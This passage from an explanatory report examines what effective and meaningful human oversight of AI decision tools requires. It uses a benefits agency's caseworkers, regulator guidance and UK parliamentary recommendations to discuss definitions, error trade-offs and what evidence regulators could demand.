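| Reads every file but has no power to reverse a refusal | Not oversight, because nobody can intervene | Not oversight | Not oversight |
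| Reads every file and can reverse refusals, but misses the mistakes | Ineffective oversight | Oversight, if the caseworker was able to recognise the mistakes | Not oversight |

Defining oversight by capacity gives the wrong result for the rubber-stamping caseworker, because the agency would get credit for a person who does nothing. Defining it by success gives the right result there, but it makes all oversight effective by definition, so nobody could ask how effective human oversight is. It also oddly implies that an attentive caseworker who missed one mistake in a thousand had stopped overseeing the tool at that moment.

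Keeping effectiveness out of the definition of oversight avoids both problems, but a law that requires only oversight then requires very little. The AI Act therefore adds the word "effectively", while some American laws include no such qualifier. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement", and counts it among the most minimal versions of the human-in-the-loop idea. An official who approved every recommendation without reading it might well satisfy that wording.

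### "Meaningful" involvement

Data protection regulators try to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring human involvement to be "meaningful". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish regulator AEPD, says that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites EU guidance that organisations cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement".

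Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London councils, explains that human review under UK data protection law is a compliance task and also helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated". If the caseworker merely clicks "confirm", the review is poor, and the agency may also have made a solely automated decision without realising it.

This seems to be common in recruitment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many of those with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that helping to configure the model that scores applicants is not enough, and that people also have to be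 involved in the decision on every candidate, not only those with high scores. If an employer interviews the top 20 applicants and lets software reject the other 280, its staff review none of the applicants the software may have wrongly rejected.

Under the Spanish guidance, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatic profiles "without any actual influence on the result". Taken literally, this includes even the most careful caseworker using the benefits tool that is always right, because they never have a reason to change anything. It would be more sensible to ask whether the caseworker would have changed a wrong result.

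The Joint Committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, takes a similar position to the regulators. After receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten hearings, it listed the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections, along with the lack of an effective remedy. Crick, a scientific adviser to a UK government department writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

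This standard concerns how reviewers reach their judgement, not how many errors they catch, and it requires them to remain independent until the final decision. A caseworker who studies each file can meet it even if they agree with the tool 4,000 times. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment who gave up correct diagnoses on the system's advice probably did not meet it.

The committee also calls for measures that would help people whose cases the system decided correctly. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wants organisations to disclose when they use AI systems with significant effects on people, and to explain fully and clearly what they use them for. The committee notes that the public sector already uses AI to detect benefit fraud. These recommendations are not law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy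 International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Why "sufficiently" needs a value judgement

The Dagstuhl definition requires overseers to aim to mitigate risks sufficiently. Measurements can show how many mistakes remain after a review, but not whether that number is low enough.

Suppose the agency can have its caseworkers concentrate on refusals or on payments:

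| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful payments left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers concentrate on refusals | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Caseworkers concentrate on payments | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Concentrating on payments leaves fewer than half as many mistakes as concentrating on refusals. It results in 80 fewer wrongful payments, but 20 more people go without money they are entitled to. If a wrongful refusal is more than four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the agency should concentrate on refusals. Whether it is that bad depends on how much a society cares about protecting ill people compared with saving public money, so no experiment can establish it.

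Similar judgements arise even when the totals are equal. Thirty wrongful refusals spread evenly across the population may be more acceptable than 30 that all fall on people with one illness. The agency also has to decide how much to spend to prevent one more mistake, and the people who decide are rarely the ones who would lose their benefits. The Dagstuhl organisers concluded that the effectiveness of oversight "requires normative judgment beyond legal mandates", so even an agency that follows the law closely will have to make some of these choices itself.

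"Sufficiently" is also ambiguous. It can describe the risk that remains or the amount by which the overseer reduces it. With the tool that is always right, the remaining risk is zero, which is low enough, but the caseworker has not reduced it. Baum and Laux avoid this ambiguity by having overseers aim to reduce risk "substantially", though by that standard an agency whose tool has almost no risk left to reduce could hardly have an overseer. It makes more sense to set a limit for the remaining risk and ask separately how much the overseer contributes to meeting it.

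### What a regulator could ask for

Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways of checking compliance, which correspond to different ideas of oversight. A checklist mostly records capacity, while an experiment measures success. The rubber-stamping caseworker would pass the checklist. Only an experiment would show that the caseworker who reads every file still misses the mistakes.

Experiments take a lot of caseworker time. If one refusal in 200 is wrong, the agency's 4,000 refusals a year contain about 20 mistakes, and collecting 100 would take five years. Researchers would therefore have to plant files with known errors. Ten are too few, because if a caseworker catches eight of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between about 71 and 87 per cent. But the planted errors also have to be rare, or the caseworker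 will be more alert than usual. If one file in 50 has a planted error, a test with 100 errors takes 5,000 reviews, or 1,250 hours at 15 minutes each, which is more than the caseworker spends on real refusals in a year.

Langer and colleagues report that organisations can achieve effective oversight only iteratively, so a single test is weak evidence of how well oversight will work in later years. The measures the seminar suggests combine both approaches. They include how well overseers detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the oversight procedure, and how the whole arrangement performs in the long run.

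A regulator could begin with evidence that costs less than a full experiment but reveals more than a checklist:

- A record of who reviews what. The AEPD expects organisations to document the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in their data protection impact assessment.
- Review times. If a caseworker confirmed 240 refusals in an eight-hour day and a file takes 15 minutes to read, they can't have read more than 32 of them.
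- Reversals that took effect. The agency should be able to produce cases in which a caseworker overruled the tool and the claimant received the money.
- A second reading. Someone who knows neither the tool's decision nor the caseworker's goes through a random sample of files, which gives an estimate of the mistakes that both missed.
- A limit chosen in advance. The agency states how many mistakes of each kind it accepts, who decided this and why, before it sees any results.

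For high-stakes decisions, or when this evidence raises doubts, the regulator could then require a test that measures how many planted errors reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they reverse.

None of this would show whether the benefits agency respects its claimants or can answer for its decisions, so an agency could do very well on planted errors and still fail on both. The regulator could check accountability by picking a refusal at random and asking the responsible official to explain it. It could check respect by asking claimants whether they knew AI was involved and whether they managed to reach someone with the power to change the result.
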